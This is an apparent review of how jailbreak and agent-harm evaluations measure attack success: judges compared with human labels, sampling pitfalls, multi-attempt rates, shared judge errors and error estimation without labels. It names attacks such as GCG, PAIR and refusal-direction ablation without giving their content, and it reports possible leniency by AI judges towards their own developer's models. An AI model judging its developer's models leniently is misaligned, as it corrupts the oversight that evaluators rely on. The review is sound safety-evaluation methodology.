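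Using the same model in an attack and as the final judge doesn't always raise the ASR. Nguyen and colleagues used Qwen3 as the final judge and in two of the attacks. In a persuasion attack, where Qwen3 wrote the prompts, the average ASR was 52.7% with Qwen3 as the final judge and 6.7% with the trained classifier. In PAIR, where Qwen3 judged the intermediate responses, the ASR was 20.7% with Qwen3 as the final judge and 46.0% with the classifier. Differences in the two judges' criteria for harm may outweigh any effect of selection. Human labels on a random sample of all responses and on the selected ones would separate the two explanations, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* has human-labelled evidence on sampling attacks.

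### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons of ASRs don't support the conclusions drawn from them. They say that the quantities being estimated must be meaningful to compare (conceptual coherence) and that each ASR must validly measure its quantity (measurement validity). In practice, this means checking what each ASR estimates, whether the tasks and attempts are comparable, and whether the judge measures success equally well in both cases.

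They illustrate the first condition with a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. A larger sample would not make the comparison fair. They found a similar mismatch in a paper that reported an ASR of 89% for an attack called Generation Exploitation, using 392 responses per prompt, and 31% for a rival, GCG, using one response per prompt. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts.

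Repeating a prompt without any attack can produce a high ASR. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unchanged prompts to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each at a high temperature, and found an ASR of 83%. In an earlier study of 17 attacks, with around 50 attempts per prompt, the best attack had an ASR of 88% on this model and most had less than 60%. An attack with 50 attempts therefore needs a baseline with 50 attempts. The comparison doesn't prove that the attacks are useless, because the studies used different judges and false positives may have inflated the 83%.

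Settings can matter in the same way. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 36 variants of one attack on Mistral-7B. The best variant had an ASR of 81%, about five times the average, but at least one variant succeeded on every prompt. All three figures are correct, but they answer different questions:

- About 16% is the ASR of a typical variant.
- 81% is the ASR of the best variant, chosen after seeing the results.
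- 100% is the ASR of an attacker who tries all 36.

Attacks given the same number of attempts may still differ in other ways. Nguyen and colleagues found that an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request beat DeepInception by 64% to 32% on Vicuna when it was allowed up to 25 responses per task and DeepInception was allowed one. When both were allowed up to five, DeepInception led by 66% to 16%. The change also reduced the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal. Counting responses also leaves out the extra calls the rewriting attack makes to the model to revise its prompts.

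The tasks need to be comparable too. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities from the study of 17 attacks. They judged that answering one of them would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, that seven were borderline and that two were harmless. A high ASR on such prompts is little evidence about a model's safety. A higher ASR for one category of harm than for another also doesn't show that a model is more vulnerable to that harm, since the prompts in that category may be easier.

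Even with the same tasks and attempts, the judge can decide which model looks safer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite results from a paper by Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion for one attack on two Claude models:

| Judge | Claude Haiku | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 24% | 40% |
| Language model | 64% | 36% |

Haiku looks safer under the rule-based judge, and Sonnet looks safer under the language model judge. A difference in overall strictness can't explain this, because switching judges raised one model's ASR by 40 percentage points and lowered the other's by 4. Either the judges make different errors on the two models, or they apply different criteria that affect the models differently. Determining which ranking is right would require human labels for both models' responses under a stated criterion, which is why Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting judge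 accuracy separately for each target model and attack.

### Attackers who retry

One reply to these criticisms is that real attackers retry. Feng and colleagues argue that attackers can automate thousands of attempts, which makes the ASR at large N a more accurate measure of operational risk than the ASR at N = 1. This is right for an attacker who needs only one harmful answer. A model that gives dangerous instructions once in 100 attempts is unsafe even if it refuses the other 99 times.

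Chouldechova and colleagues' argument is compatible with this. They list success in at least one of N attempts among the quantities that an ASR can estimate, and object to comparing it with success in a single attempt. An ASR over N attempts is legitimate if the study states N and uses the same N for everything it compares. The realistic value of N depends on the attacker. Someone running an open-weight model on their own computer can make as many attempts as their time and hardware allow, whereas a company that offers its model online may limit or ban a user after repeated harmful requests.

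To benefit from a high ASR at large N, the attacker must also be able to recognise the successful response. This is easy for an insulting message or a fake news story but much harder for technical instructions, where a novice may be unable to tell one correct answer from 99 plausible but wrong ones. In that case the ASR overstates what the attacker gains, even if the judge makes no mistakes.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend publishing the ASR as a curve over the number of attempts, N, alongside a curve for the unmodified requests. Readers can then choose the N that fits the attacker they are concerned about and check whether a ranking holds across the range. False positives also accumulate as N grows, so human checks are most useful on the tasks that succeed only at the largest N.

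## How judges compare with human labels

Any correction for judge error depends on human labels, so it matters how closely judges match them. Published estimates range from agreement on about 95% of responses to little better than a coin flip. The studies differ in which responses people labelled, how many of those were harmful and what the labellers counted as harm, which could explain much of the gap.

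### StrongREJECT's human study

In 2024, Souly and colleagues compared human ratings with scores from two versions of their StrongREJECT judge and seven other judges. They used 17 jailbreaks and 60 harmful prompts against GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 and Dolphin. Few of the jailbreaks worked on the first three models, so they added Dolphin, a version of Mixtral without safety training, to get more harmful responses. Five hired labellers rated each response from 1 to 5 for how fully the jailbreak had worked, until the $2,500 budget ran out. The median rating, rescaled from 0 to 1, was the reference label for each of the 1,361 responses.

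| Judge | Bias | Mean absolute error | Spearman's ρ for ranking jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase list | +0.48 | 0.580 | −0.39 |
| Prompt that checks for refusal | +0.35 | 0.407 | −0.29 |
| PICT (prompted judge) | +0.23 | 0.291 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4 Judge | +0.21 | 0.262 | 0.16 |
| PAIR's judge | +0.15 | 0.205 | 0.25 |
| OpenAI Moderation | −0.16 | 0.197 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.090 | 0.82 |
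| StrongREJECT, fine-tuned model | −0.02 | 0.084 | 0.90 |
| StrongREJECT, prompted rubric | +0.01 | 0.077 | 0.85 |

Bias is the average judge score minus the average human score, and the mean absolute error is the average size of the gap between the judge and human scores for each response. The last column compares how people and judges ranked the jailbreaks used against GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it doesn't measure agreement on single responses. The ranking covers only 17 jailbreaks, so the approximate 95% intervals are wide (0.56 to 0.93 for the HarmBench classifier), and those for the top three judges overlap heavily.

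The phrase list overrated responses by almost half the scale and tended to rank the jailbreaks in the opposite order to the human labels. To find out why, Souly and colleagues applied 37 jailbreaks to requests for Dolphin, a model that answers harmful requests even without a jailbreak. The jailbreaks that best prevented refusals in other models tended to make Dolphin's answers less useful. They also lowered GPT-4o's scores on 171 harmless exam questions. A phrase list can therefore give its highest scores to the jailbreaks that most reduce the quality of the answers.

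Most of the StrongREJECT rubric's advantage over GPT-4 Judge came from responses that people rated as completely harmless. The published errors imply that these made up about three-quarters of the responses. On the rest, the average error was 0.196 for the StrongREJECT rubric and 0.212 for GPT-4 Judge, a difference well within the margin of error. GPT-4 Judge did much worse overall because it gave substantial scores to harmless responses.

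Because so many of the responses are harmless, a judge can also get a low average error by flagging almost nothing. In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026) tested other judges on the same 1,361 responses and counted 291 of them as harmful. One small language model flagged about 17 responses and missed 281 of the harmful ones. Its average error was 0.191, still lower than that of six of the seven judges that Souly and colleagues had compared with their own.

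### Eight judges on the same responses

Wan and colleagues gave eight judges the same 2,080 responses to 520 harmful requests. Four of the judges were published prompts run on GPT-4o. The responses came from Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B under two attacks. GCG adds an optimised string of characters to the request, and refusal-direction ablation edits the model's internal activity to suppress refusal. One author labelled the 1,040 GCG responses and found 48 successes.

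| Judge | Successes missed (of 48) | False alarms | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no prompt with criteria for harm | 9 | 8 | 0.81 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 0.79 |
| Yes/no prompt without criteria | 10 | 12 | 0.76 |
| 0–10 prompt with criteria | 7 | 24 | 0.71 |
| Phrase list | 7 | 27 | 0.69 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 0.65 |
| 1–5 prompt without criteria | 16 | 16 | 0.65 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 0.21 |

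Judges with the same κ can make different kinds of error. The HarmBench classifier and the 1–5 prompt both have a κ of 0.65, but the classifier gives an ASR of 3.2% and the prompt gives 4.6%. The prompt's ASR equals the human one even though a third of its flags are wrong, because its misses and false alarms are equal in number. Using the stricter cut-off described earlier lowers the prompt's κ to 0.31, a bigger change than switching between any two of the other judges, excluding OpenAI Moderation.

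The phrase list did better here than the HarmBench classifier but was the worst judge in the StrongREJECT study, probably because the attacks differed. When a model under GCG doesn't refuse, it often gives a harmful answer, so the absence of a refusal phrase is evidence that the attack succeeded. In the StrongREJECT study, many jailbreaks produced empty answers that also contained no refusal phrase. A judge's ranking in one study is therefore a poor guide to its ranking on a different set of attacks.

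Two judges ordered the models in opposite ways:

| Label source | ASR, Llama-2 | ASR, Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

Both reversals occurred because the judges' error rates differed between the two models. The HarmBench classifier detected 17 of the 22 successes against Llama-2 but only 10 of the 26 against Llama-3, and 14 of its 16 misses on Llama-3 were answers to misinformation requests, such as fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation wrongly flagged 11 of Llama-2's responses and 34 of Llama-3's. The phrase list identified 32 of those 34 as refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. After correction for multiple tests, only OpenAI Moderation showed a statistically significant difference between the models, and the human labels showed no clear difference.

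Large differences were more robust. All eight judges gave refusal-direction ablation a higher success rate than GCG, by at least 58 percentage points on each model. But nobody labelled the ablation responses, so the judges' accuracy on them is unknown.

The main limitation of the labels is that one person assigned them all. The annotator wrote the criterion after labelling 520 pilot responses, kept it fixed for the main set, and didn't see the judges' verdicts. These precautions reduce bias, but they don't measure how often another person would assign a different label. If two people applying this criterion agreed with a κ of only about 0.8, the best judge would already agree with the annotator as well as a second person would.

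Wan and colleagues also point out that annotators can apply a criterion only as far as their knowledge allows. Someone with programming experience can tell whether code would work, but may accept an invented historical claim about an unfamiliar country. Most red-teaming papers give annotators little guidance. Of the 76 that Wan and colleagues reviewed, five developed their own definition of harmfulness and 23 gave none.

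### Near-chance accuracy in *A Coin Flip for Safety*

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, a preprint from March 2026, reports much worse agreement. The researchers tested four open-weight models on 100 HarmBench requests, both as written and with four attacks applied, and collected over 6,600 human labels. They compared these labels with the verdicts of the HarmBench classifier, Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard and JailJudge.

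Accuracy depended on the combination of attack and target model. On responses to plain requests, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy ranged from 45% for Llama-3.1-8B to 58% for Gemma-3-27B. A different cut-off would not have helped much. For JailJudge on Llama-3.1-8B's responses, AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across attacks. Judge scores showed no consistent relationship with the 1–5 human ratings, and averaging several judges didn't produce a clear one.

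People labelled only responses that a fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge model had already flagged by scoring them above 0.5, so the labels can't show how much harm a judge would miss in a full run.

For the comparison by attack and model, the researchers also drew equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses from each combination, which left 2,746 responses. Always answering "harmless" would be right on 50% of this set, on about 78% of all the labelled responses, and on an even larger share of a typical run. An accuracy of 50% here means that the judge can't separate harmful from harmless responses among those StrongREJECT had flagged, not that it gets half of all responses wrong.

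The same filter also affects the paper's finding that human harm ratings stayed flat as the attacks optimised their prompts. Suppose StrongREJECT flags 2% of responses at the start of an attack and 40% at the end, and half of the flagged responses are harmful each time. The share of all responses that are harmful rises from 1% to 20%, but the ratings of flagged responses don't change. According to an appendix, the filter probably removed refusals and so raised the harm ratings at the start. The flat ratings are consistent with optimisation mainly overcoming refusals rather than making the answers more harmful, but they aren't evidence that overall harm stayed flat.

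Some of the published counts conflict. The abstract gives 6,642 labels and the list of contributions gives 6,442. The first is probably right, because it equals the 2,370 labels from the researchers plus the 4,272 from hired labellers. The paper also lists 1,437 responses as harmful (78%) and 5,205 as harmless (22%), with the percentages swapped. It calls this split "relatively balanced", although harmless responses outnumber harmful ones by more than three to one.

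If the counts are right and the percentages are swapped, only 22% of the responses that StrongREJECT flagged were harmful according to people. This is the paper's most important result for red-teaming, because an ASR counts only flagged responses. In one comparison, the Best-of-N attack, which samples thousands of slightly altered prompts, had the highest ASR before the researchers multiplied each ASR by the judge's precision, and the lowest afterward.

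That correction is too severe when a task has several flagged responses, since only one of them needs to be harmful. The researchers therefore recommend collecting several per task. If each had an independent 22% chance of being harmful, ten flagged responses would include at least one harmful response about 91% of the time. But collecting more adds little on tasks where the judge keeps making the same mistake.

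### Clear and contested responses

A judge can be highly accurate overall and close to chance on difficult responses. Suppose a run has 900 clear responses, mostly plain refusals, and 100 contested ones. A judge that is right on 99.5% of the clear responses and 55% of the contested ones gets 895.5 + 55 = 950.5 right on average, an accuracy of about 95%. A researcher could therefore correctly report an accuracy of about 95% from a random sample or about 55% from contested responses alone.

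Wan and colleagues' data have this structure. All eight judges rejected 918 of the 1,040 labelled responses and accepted 10. They split on the other 112, which include 39 of the 48 human-labelled successes. The best judge was right on 98.4% of all the responses. From the published error counts, its accuracy on the 112 contested responses must have been between 86% and 91%. OpenAI Moderation was right on 92.3% of all the responses but on only 29–35% of the contested ones, where always answering "no" would have scored 65%. (Selecting responses on which the judges disagree guarantees some errors, since at least one judge must be wrong on each.)

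Contested responses have a disproportionate effect on the attack success rate (ASR). Even when a judge labels every plain refusal correctly, the ASR depends on which of the remaining responses it counts as successes. A judge with 95% overall accuracy can therefore still produce a badly wrong ASR.

One response is to avoid requests that are hard to judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* introduces ReliableBench, which keeps the 41 of its 100 requests on which the four judges were most accurate. Average accuracy rises to 70%, from 57% according to the text or 53% according to a figure caption. Some of the gain would probably disappear on new responses, because the researchers chose the requests using the same labels on which they measured accuracy. Removing requests can also leave some harms untested. If judges struggle with subtle propaganda, for example, removing those requests would make the scores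 more reliable, but the benchmark would no longer test for that harm.

### Small validations with high agreement

In many papers, researchers label a few hundred responses to check a judge before relying on it. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, compared four judges this way before testing combinations of defences. From each of ten experiments, they took 25 responses that a majority of automated judges had labelled as successes and 25 that a majority had labelled as failures, then labelled all 500 themselves.

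| Judge | Accuracy, no defence | κ, no defence | Accuracy, with defence | κ, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 82.0% | 0.64 | 90.0% | 0.80 |
| GPT-4 judge | 81.4% | 0.64 | 84.7% | 0.69 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 71.4% | 0.38 | 74.7% | 0.49 |
| ShieldLM | 69.4% | 0.34 | 78.7% | 0.57 |

Responses from defended models look easier to judge, but the choice of experiments may explain this. Luo and Han included four experiments in which many of the automated labels looked questionable, and chose them for that reason. The published accuracies fit a split of 350 undefended and 150 defended responses, which would put all four in the undefended group. With that split, if the HarmBench classifier was right on 90% of the other undefended responses, it must have been right on only 76% of those from the four experiments.

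Sampling equal numbers of apparent successes and failures also makes missed harm look rarer than it is. Suppose a judge flags 50 of 1,000 responses, and people label 25 flagged and 25 unflagged ones. They find 23 of the flagged responses and 2 of the unflagged ones harmful. In this sample, the judge detects 23 of 25 harmful responses, or 92%. But if the same share of all 950 unflagged responses is harmful, the judge missed 76 harmful responses and correctly flagged only 46, so its sensitivity is about 38%. Weighting each group by its size in the full run corrects the estimate.

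Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) report even higher agreement in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, a study of where language models represent refusal internally. They used Llama Guard 3 to score attacks, and two human raters agreed with it 94.8% of the time (κ = 0.90). Bosco and Srinivasan add that the judge's few mistakes all overstated attack success, so they don't make the paper's defence look better than it is.

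These figures can't describe the judge's accuracy in every part of the study. Together, 94.8% agreement and a κ of 0.90 imply that roughly half of the labels were successes. If every disagreement was a false alarm, the judge wrongly flagged about a tenth of the harmless responses in the sample. But with the defence active, it flagged only 5% of one model's responses under one attack and 1% under another, so its false-alarm rate must have been lower there. The defended responses were probably easier to judge, since most were refusals. Agreement among four automated judges in the same study was only 72.8%, which also suggests that many responses were less clear-cut than the human check implies.

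### One classifier in different samples

The HarmBench classifier appears in most of these studies, and its apparent quality varies greatly among them. Gao's earlier comparison used 596 labels from the HarmBench project itself.

| Labelled responses | Share harmful | Accuracy | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao | 45% | 90% | 0.80 |
| Wan and colleagues | 5% | 97% | 0.65 |
| Luo and Han, with defence | about half | 90% | 0.80 |
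| Luo and Han, no defence | about half | 82% | 0.64 |
| *A Coin Flip for Safety*, plain requests to Gemma-3-27B | half | up to 58% | up to 0.16 |
| *A Coin Flip for Safety*, plain requests to Llama-3.1-8B | half | as low as 45% | as low as −0.10 |

Sampling could account for most of the drop in the last two rows. In Gao's sample, the classifier detected 97% of harmful responses. If it does the same here but repeats 80% of StrongREJECT's false alarms, its accuracy on a balanced set of responses that StrongREJECT flagged would be (97% + 20%) / 2 = 58.5%. If it repeats all of the false alarms, its accuracy would be 48.5%. The reported 45% is within sampling error of 48.5%, because the balanced set averages only about 137 responses per combination of attack and model.

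Shared mistakes are plausible, since about 11,000 of the 15,000 responses in the fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge's training data came from HarmBench. The near-chance results therefore don't prove the paper's claim that attacks make the classifier worse. They do suggest that the classifier would be a poor second check on responses that StrongREJECT has flagged.

κ also depends on prevalence, the share of responses that are harmful, and usually falls when harmful responses are rare. If the HarmBench classifier had kept its error rates from Gao's sample, it would have had a κ of 0.32 and an accuracy of 85% on Wan and colleagues' responses. Its actual κ was 0.65, because it produced far fewer false positives, although it also missed far more harmful responses. Prevalence can't explain that change in error rates, but the attacks, the target models and the annotators' criteria also differed between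 the two samples.

The criteria differ mainly in whether a response has to be useful. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, labellers rated willingness to comply, so malicious code that would never run could still count as harmful. If the request is severe, Wan and colleagues also count instructions that wouldn't work as a successful attack, but the answer has to address the request. When a model agreed to explain how to make a bomb and then gave a recipe for a sauce, they labelled the attack a failure. StrongREJECT is meant to measure how much the response would help an attacker.

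Changing the criterion for human labels can lower a judge's agreement with them, even if the judge stays the same. Suppose a target model complies with 20% of requests, and 60% of those answers are usable. A judge that detects compliance perfectly has a κ of 1 against labels for willingness, but against labels for usable harm, its precision is 60% and its κ is 0.71.

However, the difference in criteria makes the low precision in *A Coin Flip for Safety* harder to explain. More responses should count as harmful under a willingness criterion than under a usefulness criterion, yet people judged that about 78% of the responses StrongREJECT scored as useful were not harmful. Most of these are probably either errors by the fine-tuned StrongREJECT model or responses, such as off-topic text, that the five-level scale doesn't clearly cover.

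### Reconstructing the request

Davis and colleagues propose an alternative to asking a language model directly whether a response fulfils a request, which can fail when the response merely sounds relevant. In one example, a user asks how to mine cryptocurrency on hacked devices without detection. The target model begins with "Certainly" but then explains how to investigate a compromised wallet, and a prompted judge labels this a successful attack.

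Their method, called the semantic reconstruction game, has three main steps:

- A language model sees only the response and writes the request that its content would answer. It leaves out anything the response merely repeats or refuses to provide. If nothing is left, the attack has failed.
- The model writes five decoys, which are similar to the original request but ask for something different.
- In five separate comparisons, the model sees the original request, the reconstruction and one decoy, and chooses which of the last two asks for the same thing as the original. It can also choose neither, which counts against the reconstruction. The attack succeeds if the reconstruction wins at least three times.

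Davis and colleagues tested the game on the human-labelled responses from StrongREJECT and HarmBench. They used three small language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters as judges, so the results below are ranges.

| Method | StrongREJECT: missed (of 291) | StrongREJECT: false alarms (of 1,070) | HarmBench: missed (of 270) | HarmBench: false alarms (of 326) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction game | 86–124 | 93–114 | 78–166 | 16–29 |
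| StrongREJECT rubric | 219–240 | 13–69 | 209–236 | 13–22 |
| Plain yes/no prompt | 128–281 | 7–105 | 112–266 | 4–59 |
| Refusal phrase at the start | 13 | 716 | 27 | 142 |

The game had the lowest average error of the methods tested on both datasets, but it still missed 29–61% of harmful responses. Davis and colleagues accept these misses to avoid false alarms, and describe the resulting ASR as conservative. The HarmBench results support this description, with an ASR of 20–36% under the game and 45% under the human labels. On the StrongREJECT responses, the ASR was 19–22% under the game and 21% under the human labels. The game wasn't consistently conservative there because harmful responses were rarer and the false alarms roughly cancelled out the misses.

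The misses follow from what the game measures. It tests whether someone could recover the request from the response, which isn't the same as whether the response fulfils it. Let r be the share of responses from which the request can be recovered, after adjustment for errors in the comparisons. Let α be the largest share of fulfilling responses that don't reveal the request, and β the largest share of other responses that do. Davis and colleagues prove that the true ASR, θ, lies within these limits:

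(r − β) / (1 − β) ≤ θ ≤ r / (1 − α)

On responses from another benchmark, SORRY-Bench, β averaged at most 0.06 in any category, while α averaged about 0.4. With those values and r = 30%, the true ASR could be from 26% to 50%. The upper limit is much further from r because many harmful answers are incomplete or could fit several requests.

The choice of judge model also affects established methods. In Souly and colleagues' study, the StrongREJECT rubric had an average error of 0.077 with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. On the same 1,361 responses, Davis and colleagues' three smaller models had errors between 0.24 and 0.39. Weaker judges could explain the larger errors, but the implementation may also differ. On SORRY-Bench, plain refusals had an average error of about 0.3 with this rubric, even though the original formula gives any recognised refusal a score of 0.

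Davis and colleagues report that changing the judge model can move an ASR by up to 82 percentage points. For I-GCG, a variant of GCG, the ASR with the plain yes/no prompt ranged from 6% to 88% across the three judge models, while the ASR with the game ranged from 36% to 48%. These differences come partly from the attacks, because each judge model also guided its own run and so scored different responses. Having all three models score the responses from every run would show how much of the 82 points comes from scoring and how much from the attacks.

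## Testing judges against one another and across measures

Human labels are expensive, so many studies check a judge by comparing it with a second judge. If both apply the same criterion, one of them is wrong whenever they disagree. Agreement is harder to interpret, because both can make the same mistake.

### Two judges of the same scenarios

*X-AgentRed* (Jung, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests language models as personal agents that carry out tasks through services such as Gmail and Slack. It examines whether an agent causes harm while fulfilling a user's harmless requests. In one scenario, an agent handling a billing dispute posts the customer's address and payment details to a Slack channel that an outside company can read.

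Each of four target models went through 250 scenarios, and Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol judged the same recordings separately. A judge flagged a scenario only if it found a harmful outcome, a plausible cause and no harmful request from the user. The published rates are enough to calculate Cohen's κ, or agreement beyond chance:

| Target model | Opus 5 flags | GPT-5.6 Sol flags | Both flag | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
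| GLM-5.2 | 52.8% | 39.6% | 31.6% | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.0% | 23.6% | 19.6% | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 28.8% | 22.4% | 18.0% | 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16.4% | 19.6% | 7.6% | 0.30 |

With GPT-5.6 Sol as the target model, the two judges disagreed on 76 of the 250 scenarios (30.4%). Their error rates must therefore add up to at least 30.4%, so at least one judge had an error rate of 15.2% or more. The table gives no upper limit on their error rates.

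The low values of κ have different causes. Opus 5 flagged almost twice as many of GPT-5.6 Sol's scenarios as the other judge did, and with flag rates that far apart, κ couldn't have exceeded 0.53. Much of that disagreement comes from a difference in strictness. For Claude Opus 4.8, the judges flagged similar numbers of scenarios, so κ could have reached 0.89, but they mostly flagged different ones.

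Despite this, both judges rank the four target models in the same order. This agreement is weaker evidence than the 1-in-24 chance of two random rankings matching would suggest, because the GPT-5.6 Sol judge clearly separates only GLM-5.2 from the rest. Its rates for the other three models span four percentage points, about one standard error of the difference between two such rates, and three models fall into a given order by chance one time in six. The target models also faced different scenarios, because X-AgentRed writes new ones in response to each model's earlier results.

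Jung and colleagues counted a success only when both judges flagged the scenario. This gave 192 successes across the four models and excluded 239 scenarios that only one judge had flagged. Under this rule, GLM-5.2's success rate is 4.2 times that of Claude Opus 4.8. If a flag from either judge were enough, the ratio would be 2.1. Both rules rank the models in the same order.

### Leniency towards a judge's own developer

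Each judge comes from the same developer as one of the target models, and GPT-5.6 Sol judged recordings of itself. If judges favour their own developer's models, the disputed scenarios should show it:

| Target model | Flagged only by Opus 5 | Flagged only by GPT-5.6 Sol | Opus 5's share of disputed flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66 | 10 | 87% |
| GLM-5.2 | 53 | 20 | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 27 | 11 | 71% |
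| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22 | 30 | 42% |

Opus 5 is usually the stricter judge, but not for Anthropic's own model. The gap between the judges is wider for OpenAI's model than for GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Leniency by each judge toward its own developer's model would produce this pattern. If the scenarios are independent, the differences are unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.02 for OpenAI's model and p < 0.001 for Anthropic's, each compared with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro combined).

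A judge that is harsh towards a competitor's model would produce the same pattern as one that favours its own developer's models. Similar mistakes would also produce it, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found such mistakes among models from one developer. For example, an agent that fails to notice that a Slack channel is open to outsiders will leak the data, and a judge with the same weakness will miss the leak. That would look like favouritism even if the judge had no tendency to excuse its developer's models.

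Four target models are too few to settle the question, because only one comes from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Any other peculiarity of those two models, or of their scenarios, could explain the result. A better test would give several models from each developer the same scenarios and have people label a random sample for each model. The answer matters for the published rates because, when both judges must agree on a success, one lenient judge can reject it.

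### Changing only the judge in a vulnerability scanner

Two language models given the same instructions are fairly similar judges. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) compares judges that differ more, using Garak, an open-source scanner that runs many kinds of attack on a model and reports an attack success rate (ASR) for each. Most of Garak's built-in judges search for fixed phrases or patterns. Erez and colleagues replaced these judges with Grok-4.1, which followed a general rubric for attack success, and kept the attacks and responses the same.

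The verdicts differed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half of responses in six of them. The share of differing verdicts sets the maximum difference in attack success rate (ASR), but the actual difference can be smaller because disagreements in opposite directions cancel. In X-AgentRed, the judges disagreed on 20.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's scenarios, but their overall rates differed by only 3.2 percentage points.

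The verdicts differed most in the "Misleading" category, where they disagreed on 97% of responses. Random guessing rarely produces so much disagreement. Erez and colleagues also had a third judge, GPT-5.2, label the responses, and Garak's judge matched it on 2% of them. The two judges were probably applying nearly opposite definitions of success.

Across the 22 unstable categories, Grok-4.1 agreed with GPT-5.2 on 89% of responses, and Garak's judges agreed with GPT-5.2 on 72%. The paper calls these figures accuracy, which assumes that GPT-5.2, itself a language model, is correct. As a check, one author labelled 200 responses, and GPT-5.2 agreed with 93% of those labels. If GPT-5.2 is wrong on fewer than about 8.5% of responses, Grok-4.1 must be more accurate than Garak's judges overall, because correcting GPT-5.2's errors couldn't close the 17-point gap even if every error had favoured Grok-4.1.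 The observed error rate of 7% is below that limit, but with 200 labels the margin of error is about 3.5 points, so the true rate could be above it.

Garak's judges, however, agreed with GPT-5.2 more often than Grok-4.1 did in four categories, including one where the attack tries to make the model reproduce missing text. Pattern matching can work well when success means producing a specific string.

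### Mistakes that judges share

High agreement can be a sign of unreliable judges. Suppose two judges are each wrong on 10% of responses. If their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of responses, and about 1% of the agreed verdicts are wrong. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, they agree on 92% and so look more reliable to someone who can see only the verdicts, but nearly 7% of the agreed verdicts are wrong.

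The value of 0.56 comes from Hossain and colleagues, who measured it for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The first two are the judges in X-AgentRed. The task was to choose the better of two responses, so the correlation may differ for harm labels, but it was similar (0.60) on a dataset of safety preferences. To express shared error as a number of independent judges, Hossain and colleagues use:

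effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For the three judges, the formula gives 1.4 on both datasets. On the safety data, majority voting was right 68% of the time, slightly less often than the average judge (71%).

Choosing judges from different developers did little to make their errors more independent in that study. The average error correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different developers and 0.40 among three Gemini models. Errors were much more independent between leading models and small open-weight ones, with a correlation of only 0.07. But the small models were less accurate, so adding them didn't always improve the majority vote.

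Shared mistakes also tend to go in the same direction. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, where judges classified how pairs of statements relate, false reports of a contradiction made up 51% of the confusions on items that all nine judges got wrong. Adding more judges with the same tendency doesn't average it out. Some apparent errors may instead come from the labels. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* lists raters' unstated conventions as one possible reason that two kinds of judge disagreed with people on the same items.

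When people can label only a few responses, they need to include a random sample of those on which the judges agree, as well as some on which they disagree. Labelling only the disagreements shows which judge is better but can't reveal mistakes the judges share. If people labelled all 76 disputed scenarios for GPT-5.6 Sol and found half of them harmful, the true success rate could still be anywhere from 15% to 85%, because the other 174 would remain unchecked.

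### Estimating error rates without reference labels

Latent-class models try to estimate the judges' error rates and the true ASR from the verdicts alone. They treat the truth about each response as an unobserved, or latent, variable. Alexander Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the best-known version in 1979, for combining reports from several observers. One common way to fit it has three steps:

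- Guess how likely each response is to be harmful, for example from the share of judges that flag it.
- Use these guesses to estimate the overall rate of harm and each judge's sensitivity and specificity.
- Use the estimated error rates to improve the guesses, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) applies the method to language-model judges and states its main assumption, that judges err independently given whether a response is actually harmful. Under that assumption, three judges provide just enough information to estimate the model's seven unknowns (one rate of harm, three sensitivities and three specificities), because their verdicts can combine in eight ways, which gives seven independent frequencies.

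A latent-class model can fit the verdicts perfectly even though its hidden variable may not be harm. Suppose 20% of responses are harmful, 20% comply but contain nothing useful, and 60% are refusals. Three judges each flag 90% of compliant responses, useful or not, and 5% of refusals, and their mistakes are independent. The model will estimate a success rate of 40%, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Those figures are correct for compliance, but the true rate of harm is 20%, and each judge's specificity for harm is about 74%. Adding more judges of the same kind would make the estimated success rate more precise, but it would still be about 40%.

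Judges can also share errors because some cases are harder than others. Most judges will recognise detailed weapon instructions, but many may miss subtle propaganda. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* makes the same point about medical tests, whose sensitivity may depend on how severe a disease is. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found in a simulation that ignoring such dependence biases the estimates, but is still much better than treating one imperfect test as the truth.

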